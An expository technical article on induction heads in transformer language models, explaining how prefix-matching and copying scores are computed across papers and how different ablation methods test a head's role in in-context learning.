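# Testing induction-head detection scores with ablations in large language models

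## Induction heads and two measures of in-context learning

Induction heads are parts of a transformer language model that continue repeated patterns. The model reads and produces text in tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. If token B came after token A earlier in a text and A appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) first described these heads, in very small models, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A few months later, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of any size. In-context learning is the improvement in a model's predictions that comes from the text it has been given, with no change to its weights.

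Researchers usually find induction heads by running a model on repeated sequences of random tokens and scoring how each head behaves. They test whether the model depends on a head by ablating it (removing or replacing its output while the model runs) and measuring what changes, but the result can disagree with the head's score.

### Attention heads, the residual stream and logits

A transformer processes a text as a sequence of positions, one per token. Each position has a vector, a list of numbers that initially encodes the token there. Every layer adds to this vector, and Elhage and colleagues call the running sum the residual stream. There are two kinds of layer. MLP layers, also called feedforward layers, work on one position at a time. Attention layers each contain several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one position to another.

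Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, set out the calculation inside a head. From the residual stream at each position, the head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. At position $i$ it compares its query with the key of every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and turns the results into weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{output}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

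Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and softmax converts a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ form the head's attention pattern. A head "attends to" a position when it gives that position a large weight. The matrix $W_O$ maps the weighted sum of values to the dimension of the residual stream, and the head adds the result to the stream at position $i$.

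After the last layer, the model converts the final vector at each position into one number for every token in its vocabulary. This number is the token's logit, and a softmax over all the logits gives the probabilities for the next token. Suppose the vocabulary had only three words, "ran", "sat" and "slept", with logits of 2, 1 and 0. The probability of "sat" would be about 24 percent. A head whose output added 2 to the logit of "sat" would lift that to about 71 percent. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, show that because the residual stream is a sum, the logits are a sum too, so a researcher can work out how much each head contributes to them directly. (A normalisation step before the logits complicates this a little, since it rescales the whole sum.)

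### The induction rule in one sentence

Olsson and colleagues illustrate the induction rule, which they write as [A][B] ... [A] → [B], with the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". The model has to predict the word after the second "cat". The rule gives "sat", because "sat" followed the first "cat".

A single attention head cannot apply this rule. The weight a head gives to a position depends only on the vectors at the current position and the position being compared. At the start, the vector at "sat" encodes the word "sat" and perhaps its position in the text. It contains no information about "cat", so the head cannot identify "sat" as the position that the second "cat" should attend to.

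A previous-token head in an earlier layer supplies the missing information. It attends from every position to the one just before it. At "sat", it attends to "cat" and writes a record of "cat" into the residual stream. In a later layer, the induction head computes its key at "sat" from that record. Its query at the second "cat" also encodes "cat", so the two match and most of the attention goes to "sat". At the second "cat", the induction head then copies "sat" by adding a vector to the residual stream that raises the logit of "sat". Elhage and colleagues use the term K-composition for one head's output feeding into another head's keys.

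If the text does continue with "sat", the same steps make "on" more likely next, and then "the", so induction heads can reproduce a whole passage. The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training, so it can be tested with random tokens. When the current token has no earlier occurrence, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to a special token at the start of the text and contribute almost nothing. Induction heads are ordinary attention heads. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that models learn them during standard training, without anyone building them into the architecture.

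Elhage and colleagues divide a head's work into two parts. The QK circuit, formed by the query and key matrices, determines where the head attends. The OV circuit, formed by the value and output matrices, determines what the head writes once it attends there. In the example, the induction head's QK circuit uses the record of "cat" at the position of "sat" and makes almost no use of the word "sat" itself, while the OV circuit uses "sat". Because the two circuits have separate weights, a head can do one job without the other. Many heads copy whatever they attend to without matching a prefix, and a head could also attend to the right token but fail to promote it. The two jobs therefore have separate scores. The prefix-matching score measures the attention that the QK circuit produces, and the copying score measures the effect of the OV circuit.

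### A mechanistic and a behavioural definition

The term "induction head" has two definitions. Elhage and colleagues defined it by mechanism. They studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. If the attention patterns are held fixed, the logits of such a model are a linear function of the tokens (normalisation aside), so multiplying the weight matrices together shows how one token affects the logit of another. In this sense, an induction head is one whose weights carry out the circuit above. Its keys draw on a previous-token head, its QK circuit favours matches between identical tokens, and its OV circuit raises the logit of the token it attends to.

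Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to check the last two properties. If the matrix that maps attended tokens to logits has a positive eigenvalue, some combination of tokens raises its own logits. A matrix whose eigenvalues are mostly positive therefore copies on average, although it may still lower the logits of particular tokens.

The two-head circuit is only the simplest way to get this behaviour. Some induction heads match several preceding tokens instead of one, with help from heads that attend further back. Olsson and colleagues also report signs of a different mechanism in GPT-2, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes its position to the induction head, which shifts that position forward by one.

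Olsson and colleagues wanted to study models with MLPs and up to 13 billion parameters, so they replaced the mechanistic definition with a behavioural one. For them, an induction head is any head that shows two properties on a repeated sequence of random tokens:

- Prefix matching: the head attends to the token that followed the current token earlier.
- Copying: the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

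Using random tokens rules out a simpler explanation. In ordinary text, a head might promote the right word because that word appeared earlier and often fits in such a place. With random tokens, no word fits better than another, so only the earlier order can help. Heads have both properties to varying degrees, so the definition is better suited to ranking heads than to listing which ones are induction heads.

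Almost all work on large models uses the behavioural definition, for practical reasons. MLPs are nonlinear, so a researcher can no longer multiply the matrices through the whole model, and the number of paths by which one head can influence another grows quickly with depth. Olsson and colleagues said they could not reverse engineer induction heads in models with MLP layers. Scoring only requires running the model on repeated random tokens and recording what every head does, which is useful because even GPT-2 XL, with 1.6 billion parameters, has 1,200 heads. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) calls the random-token test the standard probe. One exception is *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026), which describes a way to pick out likely induction heads in models of up to 7 billion parameters from a quantity computed on their weights, but the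 method is still checked against the score on repeated random tokens.

The two definitions are easy to confuse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, introduces induction heads as a circuit of at least two heads but cites Olsson and colleagues, whose definition concerns the behaviour of a single head. The essay *Some common confusion about induction heads*, written after six months of interpretability research at Redwood Research, argues that this confusion misleads readers, who learn the two-head mechanism from small models, hear that induction heads matter in large ones, and conclude that researchers have found the same mechanism there. A high score on random tokens does not show that the mechanism is present. The essay mentions a convenient usage from interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's glossary, which keeps "induction circuit" for the mechanism and "induction head"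 for a head that shows the behaviour.

### Token-loss difference and few-shot accuracy

"In-context learning" also has two meanings, each measured differently. The first is based on the fact that later tokens in a text are usually easier to predict than earlier ones. A model's loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token, measured in nats, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Token-loss difference measures this first kind of in-context learning as the average loss on the 50th token of a text minus the average loss on the 500th.

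Suppose a model's average loss is 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.5 nats at the 500th, so its token-loss difference is 0.5 nats. The model typically assigns the correct token a probability of about 5 percent at the 50th position and about 8 percent at the 500th.

Olsson and colleagues, who introduced this measure, subtract in the opposite order and call the result the "in-context learning score". The same model would score −0.5, and a more negative score would mean a greater benefit from context. (In one passage of their paper, they describe the subtraction the other way round.) Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, reversed the sign and proposed the name "token-loss difference" to avoid confusion with the second meaning. The choice of the 50th and 500th tokens is somewhat arbitrary. The language and type of a text are usually clear by the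 50th token, and the 500th is close to the end of the 512-token samples that Olsson and colleagues used.

The second meaning is learning a task from a few solved examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt give a model ten pairs of inputs and outputs, followed by one new input, and check whether the model produces the right output. For example, a prompt might list ten countries with their capitals and end with "Norway". Few-shot accuracy is the percentage of these prompts that the model answers correctly.

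Olsson and colleagues chose the loss measure because it covers everything a model gains from context and does not depend on a choice of tasks. They acknowledged that it does not isolate any particular ability. A repeated surname in a story lowers the loss on late tokens, and so does an established topic or style. Token-loss difference also does not measure how well the model predicts overall. A model with losses of 2.0 and 1.5 nats gets the same 0.5 as the one above, although it predicts better at both points. Damage to a model can even increase the difference. If the losses rose from 3.0 and 2.5 to 3.4 and 2.7, the difference would grow to 0.7 even though the model predicted worse at both points.

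The induction rule is more obviously connected to the first measure than to the second. Literal copying helps predict repeated names and phrases, but it can't produce "Oslo" if the word appears nowhere in the prompt about capitals. To explain such cases, Olsson and colleagues suggest that the same heads, or heads much like them, also complete patterns approximately, by finding an earlier case that resembles the current one and continuing in an analogous way. Whether induction heads matter for few-shot tasks depends largely on whether this is right or whether other heads are responsible, such as the function-vector heads that Yin and Steinhardt compare with induction heads.

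### Why a score cannot stand in for an ablation

A score measures what a head does on artificial input. We can't infer from it what the model loses when the head is ablated, or vice versa.

A head can score highly and still make little difference when researchers remove it. If two heads promote the same token, the model may do nearly as well with only one of them. Olsson and colleagues note that the normalisation before the logits can further hide the loss by rescaling what remains. The head may also be of little use in the test, as when the answer to a few-shot question is not in the prompt.

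A low-scoring head can still matter a great deal, because it may respond to the grammar, topics and meanings that ordinary text has and random tokens lack. A large effect from removing a head also doesn't prove that the head has an important role. In a model with MLPs, removing a head's output shifts the input to later layers, and Olsson and colleagues point out that this shift alone could disrupt neurons there, even if the head had no meaningful function.

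Even when a head has a high score and ablating it harms the model, the harm may not come from the loss of induction. *Some common confusion about induction heads* suggests that certain heads carry out complicated processing on natural text and use induction only on random tokens, where nothing else is available to them. Olsson and colleagues describe a head that copies random sequences but, given the same sentence in several languages, attends to the word that comes next in the translation. If ablating such a head made a model worse at translation, that would be evidence that the head matters, but it would not show whether literal copying played a part.

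## How the prefix-matching and copying scores are computed

Olsson and colleagues described the procedures for the prefix-matching and copying scores in words, and researchers who wrote their own versions filled in the details differently, so a score of 0.4 in one paper may not be comparable to a score of 0.4 in another.

### The prefix-matching score

Olsson and colleagues score a head's prefix matching in five steps:

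1. Draw 25 random tokens, leaving out the most common and least common tokens in the vocabulary.
2. Write this block four times in a row and put a start-of-sequence token in front.
3. Run the model and record the head's attention pattern.
4. For each token in the second, third and fourth copies, look up the tokens that followed its earlier occurrences, and average the attention the head pays to them. (Their own sentence has "preceded" instead of "followed", evidently a slip.)
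5. Do the same for 10 sequences and average the results.

Suppose the block had only three tokens, x, y and z, and appeared twice: x y z x y z. At the second x, the head should attend to the first y, and at the second y it should attend to the first z. At the second z, it should attend to the second x, which followed the first z. A head that gives these three tokens weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 scores 0.8.

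For two copies of a block of $L$ tokens, the score is

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=L+1}^{2L} \alpha_{i,\,i-L+1}$$

where $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$, as before. A head with no preference among positions still scores slightly above zero. At position $i$ it gives each available position a weight of $1/i$, so with two copies of 50 tokens it scores

$$\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=51}^{100}\frac{1}{i} \approx 0.014.$$

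Later researchers changed the length of the block, the number of copies and the number of sequences. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) scored all 4,608 heads of OPT-66B, an open model from Meta. It kept the four copies but used 100 sequences, with blocks of 25 to 223 tokens, because the model accepts much longer inputs than the original test used. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) scored two newer open models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, using five sequences with four copies of a 50-token block. Both papers excluded the most common 4 percent and the least common 4 percent of tokens.

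Yin and Steinhardt used two copies of 50 tokens and averaged over 1,000 sequences. Their score comes from TransformerLens, an open-source library for studying language model internals. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) also used two copies, but of 1,000 tokens, and chose common tokens rather than excluding the most common ones. Its formula skips the last token of the second copy, which makes almost no difference at that length.

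| Version | Tokens per block | Copies | Sequences | Perfect head | Uniform attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | 25 | 4 | 10 | 0.5, read literally | 0.015 |
| Bansal and colleagues | 25 to 223 | 4 | 100 | 1 | 0.004 to 0.031 |
| Crosbie and Shutova | 50 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.016 |
| Yin and Steinhardt | 50 | 2 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.014 |
| Bajaj and colleagues | 1,000 | 2 | not stated | 1 | 0.0007 |

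The last two columns give the scores that two hypothetical heads would get, one that puts all its attention on correct targets and one that attends equally everywhere. These values follow from each version's description.

### Why a perfect head can score 0.5

With two copies, each token in the second copy has one correct target, but with four copies, each token in the fourth copy has three, one for each earlier occurrence. A head's attention weights at any position add up to 1, so the head cannot give all three targets a weight of 1.

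Olsson and colleagues describe the score as the average of all the attention entries that point to a correct target. The second copy contributes $L$ such entries, the third $2L$ and the fourth $3L$, for a total of $6L$. At each of the $3L$ positions in those copies, a perfect head puts its total attention weight of 1 on correct targets, so its average is $3L/6L = 0.5$.

Bansal and colleagues published pseudocode that avoids this. It adds up the attention from each position to all its correct targets, sums these totals over all positions, and divides by $3L$, the number of positions. A perfect head scores 1, however it splits its attention among the earlier copies. Crosbie and Shutova presumably summed over the targets too, since they say they follow Bansal and colleagues and report scores as high as 0.98. However, they describe their score as an average over the tokens that followed earlier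 occurrences, which sounds more like the first method.

On the same four-copy sequences, the first method gives every head exactly half the score that the second does. The ranking of the heads stays the same, but a threshold of 0.3 under the second method corresponds to 0.15 under the first.

The two-copy versions can differ in a similar way. Yin and Steinhardt add up the 50 attention weights and divide by the "total attention mass". If this means the attention from the 50 tokens in the second copy, a perfect head scores 1. If it means the attention from all 100 tokens, the same head scores 0.5, because the tokens in the first copy add to the total but have no earlier copy to match.

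The documentation for TransformerLens' *head_detector* module describes a function that compares a head's attention pattern with an ideal pattern, using either multiplication or absolute differences. If a head puts 0.7 of its attention on the correct target and 0.3 elsewhere, multiplying by the ideal pattern leaves 0.7. The absolute differences add up to 0.6, because 0.3 is missing from the target and another 0.3 is in the wrong places. The user can also exclude the start token or the current token from the comparison.

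Differences like these may explain a puzzling result from Bajaj and colleagues. They report a mean score of 0.34 across the heads of Llama-3.1-8B, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and means of 0.26 to 0.54 for the base versions of four models. Under their formula, uniform attention would score 0.0007. To score 0.34, the average Llama head would have to put a third of its attention on the right token out of more than a thousand. Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3 percent of heads in the closely related Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or more. Even if all the others had scored just under 0.3, the mean would have been at most about 0.32. The models and test sequences differ, but a difference in the code seems a more likely explanation. The scores from Bajaj and colleagues may still rank heads usefully within a model, but they shouldn't be compared with scores from other papers.

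### The copying score

The copying test uses a separate sequence, in which the tokens do not repeat. Olsson and colleagues compute the score as follows:

1. Draw 25 random tokens, again leaving out the most and least common ones, and run the model on them.
2. Take the head's output and multiply it by the unembedding matrix, which converts residual-stream vectors into logits. The result is the head's direct effect on the logit of every token.
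3. Subtract the mean effect, then apply a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Only the tokens that the head promotes more than average remain.
4. Divide the remaining effect on the token the head attends to by the remaining effect on all tokens in the sequence.
5. Rescale the result to run from −1 to 1, and average over 10 sequences.

Suppose a sequence contains five tokens, and the head attends to the first and raises their logits by 5, 3, 1, 1 and 0. Subtracting the mean, 2, leaves 3, 1, −1, −1 and −2. The ReLU sets the negative values to 0, so the attended token's share of the total is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75.

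The rescaling is less clear because a share should run from 0 to 1, but Olsson and colleagues give a range of 0 to 0.5 before rescaling. One formula with this range counts the attended token twice in the denominator. In the example, it gives 3/(3 + 4), or about 0.43, which becomes 0.71 on the final scale. The ordinary share, 0.75, would become 0.5. With either formula, a head that promotes only the attended token gets 1 and a head that promotes only other tokens gets −1, but the scores in between differ.

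Bansal and colleagues do not rescale, so their copying scores run from 0 to 1. They use longer sequences, of 100 to 892 tokens, and count only the token that receives the most attention at each position. At each step, they compare that token with the tokens the head could have attended to.

This version also applies a softmax to the head's logits before subtracting the mean. The softmax exaggerates large differences. In the example above, the first token's value after the softmax is more than seven times the second's, and the second falls below the mean, so the share rises from 0.75 to 1. If the head's effects on the logits were a hundred times smaller, the softmax would hardly change their proportions and the share would stay close to 0.75. The score therefore rewards strong outputs as well as selective copying.

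*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2026) uses a similar measure, which it calls "logit attribution". This measures the head's effect on the token that should come next, so a head that attends to the wrong place will usually score badly even if it copies what it finds there. The paper reports that logit attribution and the prefix-matching score are highly correlated, which is more likely when both depend on attending to the right token.

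Aoyama and colleagues point out that all of these versions measure only the direct path from the head to the logits and miss any effect the head has through later layers. The ReLU also discards information about suppression. A head that strongly lowers the logit of the token it attends to gets the same minimum score as a head that ignores that token and promotes others.

### Why many heads copy

A high copying score is much weaker evidence of induction than a high prefix-matching score. The copying score measures whether a head promotes the token it attends to, wherever that token is. A head that always attends to the current token and promotes it can get a perfect score, even though it would predict "cat" after "cat". Many heads in one-layer transformers also copy, although these models are too shallow to form induction heads by the usual two-step mechanism.

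Bansal and colleagues found the same imbalance in OPT-66B, where a small group of heads had high prefix-matching scores and a larger number had high copying scores. They ranked the heads by an estimate of their importance for 14 language tasks and removed the least important ones first. The total copying score of the remaining heads fell quickly and steadily, which means many unimportant heads could copy. The total prefix-matching score began to fall sharply only after they had removed 40 percent of the heads.

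Crosbie and Shutova used this finding to justify ranking heads by prefix matching alone. This is reasonable if the aim is to avoid a list full of ordinary copying heads. But it also lets in heads that attend to the right token without promoting it, so the list does not fully meet Olsson and colleagues' definition.

### What random tokens leave untested

Random tokens remove clues from grammar and meaning, and they also make the correct target unambiguous. Bansal and colleagues draw the tokens in a block without replacement, so each occurs only once per block. If a block contained x y and later x z, either y or z would be a valid target for a head at the next x. Short blocks rarely contain duplicates even when tokens are drawn with replacement. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the chance is roughly 0.6 percent for a block of 25.

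Bansal and colleagues left out the most and least common tokens to reduce the influence of text the model memorised in training. A very common token might lead the model to expect a particular next token regardless of context. Bajaj and colleagues used only common tokens, so they lost part of this protection.

If a block repeats exactly, the nearest correct target is always the same distance back. With blocks of 50 tokens, a head that attended a fixed 49 positions back would score perfectly without comparing any tokens. Such a head may be unlikely, but varying the block length, as Bansal and colleagues did, largely rules it out.

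The test also can't distinguish heads that match one token from heads that match several. Once a repeat of the sequence is under way, the current token is preceded by the same tokens as its earlier occurrences, so both kinds of head attend to the same place. In ordinary text they could behave quite differently, because a common word such as "the" has many earlier occurrences, and a head can only choose between them by also matching the tokens before it.

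A score also applies only to the distances tested. A head that finds a match 24 tokens back might fail to find one 999 tokens back. High scores in the original test and in the 1,000-token version are therefore evidence of somewhat different abilities, even if the code is identical.

The largest gap is between how heads behave on random tokens and how they behave on ordinary text. *Some common confusion about induction heads* treats the scores as a good way to find heads that may process context, but only as a first step in learning what those heads do. In the comments, a reader asked whether some heads might perform induction on ordinary text but not on random tokens, which are very unlike the training data. The reply left the question open but mentioned heads in GPT-2 small that depend heavily on distant context despite low induction scores.

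### The start token

Without a start token, an induction head that finds no match has to attend to an ordinary token. Olsson and colleagues say that without the start token, some heads that matched prefixes on real text got "anomalously low scores" on the test sequences. They used a start token in the prefix-matching test but mistakenly left it out of the copying test.

The copying test may not measure how well an induction head copies when induction is possible. The test's tokens do not repeat, so the head never finds a match, and its score depends on what it does with whichever token it attends to by default.

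Including the start token also affects the score. Suppose a head gives 60 percent of its attention to the start token, 30 percent to the correct target and 10 percent to other tokens. Its prefix-matching score is 0.3, but it would be 0.75 if the researcher excluded the start token and divided by the remaining attention. The 0.3 measures how much of the head's total attention goes to induction, while the 0.75 measures how selectively it attends to the correct target among the ordinary tokens.

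Attention to the first token is common. COAI Research's *05 induction heads*, a tutorial on Llama-3.2-1B, classifies the model's 512 heads by their attention patterns on a short English sentence and labels 510 of them as first-token heads, using a threshold of 0.3. Two heads in the same model score about 0.89 on the induction test, so a head that attends to the first token on one input can still show strong induction on another.

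The Llama 3 tokenizer, the program that converts text into tokens, normally adds a start token automatically, while the GPT-2 tokenizer does not. A researcher who runs the same script on both models may therefore give them different tests without noticing.

### Thresholds and rank cut-offs

To ablate induction heads, researchers have to decide how many high-scoring heads to include. They can choose every head that scores above a fixed threshold, or take a fixed percentage of heads from the top of the ranking.

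In Llama-3-8B, the two approaches happen to agree fairly well. About 31 of the model's 1,024 heads, or 3 percent, score 0.3 or more. Crosbie and Shutova ablate the top 1 percent and the top 3 percent, which is about 10 and 31 heads in this model, and 23 and 69 of the 2,304 heads in InternLM2-20B. Yin and Steinhardt take the top 2 percent, to separate heads that clearly perform induction from the many that barely do. This gives 20 heads in a model with 1,024, but only one in Pythia-70M, which has 48.

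A rank cut-off always produces a list, even for a model with no induction heads. It also puts the last head included and the first one left out in different categories, although their scores may be almost equal. A fixed threshold can return an empty list, which is useful when a model has no strong induction heads. But a suitable threshold depends on how researchers calculate the score, so one that works for one test may be meaningless for another.

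Aoyama and colleagues show that the threshold depends heavily on input length. They trained small models with different context sizes and simulated random attention to see what scores could arise by chance. To exceed chance at the 1 percent level, a head needed a score of 0.72 with a context of four tokens, 0.35 with eight and 0.16 with 16. A threshold of 0.3 would therefore be too low for a context of eight tokens, but in a sequence of 100 tokens it is about 20 times the score that uniform attention would give.

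### Where the high-scoring heads are

The distribution of scores varies with the type and size of model, and Olsson and colleagues found that it was sharper in their small models than in their large ones. In both, heads with positive prefix-matching scores were more likely to have positive copying scores, especially at the top of the prefix-matching range. However, many copying heads do not match prefixes.

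Model size has less effect on how high the scores go. Yin and Steinhardt found similar induction scores across 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The highest score rose slightly with size, while the mean of the top 2 percent fell slightly. If ablating induction heads has different effects in small and large models, the scores alone are unlikely to explain the difference.

The location of the heads is less consistent, so researchers can't assume that a head in the middle of one model has a counterpart at the same depth in another. In Olsson and colleagues' small attention-only models, induction heads formed in the last layer. In their small models with MLPs and five or six layers, more formed in the second-to-last layer, and in their models with 24 and 40 layers, most were in the first half. Yin and Steinhardt also found most induction heads in early to middle layers. But in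 OPT-66B, which has 64 layers, Bansal and colleagues found the high prefix-matching scores from layer 31 upwards and most of the high copying scores from layer 41 upwards.

### Checking the scores against the weights

A behavioural score is more convincing if it agrees with a measure that does not depend on the test sequence. Olsson and colleagues compared behavioural scores with measures computed from the weights of small attention-only models.

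For copying, they used the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of the matrix that maps an attended token to its effect on the logits. They divided the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values:

$$\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\sum_k |\lambda_k|}$$

The result is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and −1 if they are all negative. Eigenvalues of 4, 2 and −1, for instance, give 5/7, or about 0.71. Olsson and colleagues report that the copying score correlates well with this measure.

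The measure for prefix matching is more complicated because an induction head depends on an earlier previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues first measure how much attention each head $k$ in an earlier layer pays to the previous token in an example text, and call on that number, here $p_k$, as a weight. They then compute

$$\mathrm{tr}\Big(\sum_k p_k\, W_E^{\top} W_{QK}^{h}\, W_{OV}^{k}\, W_E\Big)$$

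for the head $h$ they want to test. $W_E$ converts tokens into vectors, and the other two matrices are the earlier head's OV circuit and the later head's QK circuit. Each entry in the combined matrix shows how much attention a position attracts when the model is at one token and another token came just before that position. The entries on the diagonal are the cases in which the two tokens are the same. The trace, written tr, adds these entries up, so a large positive value means that the head tends to match identical tokens. It also equals the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues.

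This measure also correlates well with the behavioural score in the small models, which is good evidence that the tests detect the two-head mechanism where researchers already know it exists. The evidence is weaker for larger models, because the trace covers only the simplest path, through a previous-token head. A head that finds matches in another way could have a high prefix-matching score and a low trace. The trace also depends on the size of the weights. When Olsson and colleagues changed a training setting that limits weight growth, the trace's curve bent visibly, although the change came after the induction heads had formed.

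### Using the scores on other model families

Many recent models, including Llama 3, use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. Llama-3-8B has 32 heads in each layer but only eight sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set. Each head still has its own queries and attention pattern, so researchers can compute its prefix-matching score in the usual way.

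Sharing keys and values makes the heads' scores less independent. If the shared keys encode the previous token at each position, all four heads in the group can use that information, and several may become induction heads. The heads also read the same values, although each has its own output weights and can write something different. Four high scores in one group may therefore depend on a single set of shared weights. Removing the shared keys or values affects all four heads, while removing one head's output leaves the other three in place.

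The same prefix-matching score can come from different mechanisms in different models, depending on how they encode token positions. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the residual stream, which makes the position-passing mechanism possible. Llama and Pythia use rotary encodings, which rotate the queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions and add nothing to the residual stream.

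With rotary encodings, the comparison between a query and a key also depends on the distance between them, so changing the block length may change a head's score. A weight-based check has to include the rotation for the distance being tested. GPT-2 has position vectors for only 1,024 tokens, so it cannot run the 2,000-token test that Bajaj and colleagues used. A comparison across model families needs a block length that every model can handle, and it has to treat the start token and calculate the score in the same way for each model.

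## How heads are ablated and what the result is compared with

After selecting heads by score, researchers can ablate them in several ways, and a head can look essential under one method but unimportant under another.

### What each intervention removes

| Intervention | What the researcher does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Replaces the head's output with zeros | Whether the model needs anything the head writes |
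| Mean ablation | Replaces the output with its average over a set of reference texts | Whether the model needs the part of the output that varies with the text |
| Resample ablation | Replaces the output with the same head's output on another text | Whether the model needs what the head writes about this text in particular |
| Pattern-preserving ablation | Replaces the output with zeros but keeps all attention patterns from an intact run | What the head contributes apart from its influence on where later heads attend |
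| Attention knockout | Blocks chosen attention links within the head | Whether the head's contribution depends on those links |

Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero, which removes even the part that is the same on every text. Mean ablation keeps that part by replacing the output with its average across texts. If one number in the output is 4, 5 and 6 on three texts, zero ablation changes it by 4, 5 and 6, while mean ablation changes it by at most 1. Later layers adapted during training to a value near 5, so a value of 0 may disrupt them even if the difference between 4 and 6 doesn't matter to them. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, argues that zero ablation therefore exaggerates a head's importance. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that a model pared down to the parts needed for one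 task had to keep more parts to perform well under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

The choice between zero and mean ablation does not always matter much. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that were important for GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The score fell by 41 percent with zero ablation and 36 percent with mean ablation, and each figure varied by 6 or 7 percentage points between samples of the problems.

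Mean ablation has a different weakness, which is that its effect depends on the reference texts. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out, it deletes only the information that varies across them. If every reference text is a few-shot prompt about capital cities, the average output may still encode that the task is about capitals. Crosbie and Shutova averaged over 500 long samples of general English, made by joining sentences from an existing dataset, while Yin and Steinhardt averaged over their few-shot tasks. Wang averaged over positions as well as texts, which also removes positional information. The average can also be a value that the head never produces, such as 0 for a head that writes 5 and −5 equally often.

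Resample ablation replaces a head's output with the output it produced on another text. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes a simple way to do this, which is to run 25 texts together and give each one the head's output from its neighbour. The replacement may carry misleading information. If the head promoted "Paris" on the other text, the model loses the right information and is also pushed towards predicting "Paris".

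Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and the misleading effect of the replacement "spoofing". To separate the two effects, they searched for the constant output that did the least damage. No constant contains information about the current text, so if zeros or another text's output do more damage than the best constant, the extra damage must come from spoofing. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences where the model has to choose the correct name from two. For the median component, the best constant did 11 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 18 percent as much as resample ablation and 33 percent as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage from the usual methods was therefore spoofing. This was one task in one small model, and the proportions may differ for the heads that matter most.

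Researchers can make resampling more precise by choosing a text that differs from the original in only one respect. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of replacing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in". Both are English text about a landmark's location, so the swap tests only what depends on the choice of landmark. To test an induction head on "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a researcher could replace the head's output with its output on "The dog sat on the mat. The cat", where "cat" has no earlier match.

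Researchers can also replace a head's output with a different head's output on the same text. The replacement still contains information about the text, so the result compares the two heads and does not show how the model performs without either.

Researchers can also keep the head but replace its attention pattern with a simple rule. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tried this in two-layer transformers and described the results in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. His rule attended to the start token and to exact matches of the form [A][B] ... [A]. It recovered about 65 percent of the loss that ablating the induction head had caused, and adding two-token matches recovered another 10 percent. Unlike an ordinary ablation, which tests whether a model depends on a head, this test measures how much of the head's contribution a proposed description can explain.

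### Freezing or blocking attention

Olsson and colleagues published results from pattern-preserving ablation, which needs two runs on each text. In the first run, they saved every attention pattern and discarded the predictions. In the second, they set one head's output to zero and forced every other head to use its saved pattern. This removed the head's effect on the values that later heads read but kept its effect on where they attended. In a transformer without MLPs, this is the same as subtracting from the logits every term that involves the head, ignoring the final normalisation.

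This method can make a previous-token head look unimportant. Such a head contributes to induction mainly by helping the induction head attend to the right place, and the saved attention patterns preserve this effect, which ordinary zero ablation would remove. For an induction head in the last layer, the two methods give the same result because no later heads depend on its output.

In deeper models, freezing the attention patterns also prevents later heads from compensating by attending elsewhere, which may bring the result closer to the ablated head's own contribution. However, the second run combines attention patterns from the intact model with values from the ablated one, a combination the model never produces in normal use.

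Attention knockout blocks chosen links between tokens without removing the head. The researcher sets a link's score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its attention weight zero. Crosbie and Shutova blocked each token from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier, since the induction rule uses these links. (Their formula names links to later tokens, which the model already blocks, so they evidently swapped the two indices.) If knockout hurts performance about as much as removing the whole head, as it often did in their few-shot experiments, the head's contribution probably depends on those links.

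Knockout has side effects too, because the remaining attention weights must still add up to 1. If a head gives 60 percent of its attention to the start token, 30 percent to the blocked target and 10 percent to other tokens, knockout raises the start token's share to about 86 percent and the other tokens' share to about 14 percent. The head's output then draws more on those tokens, as well as no longer drawing on the target.

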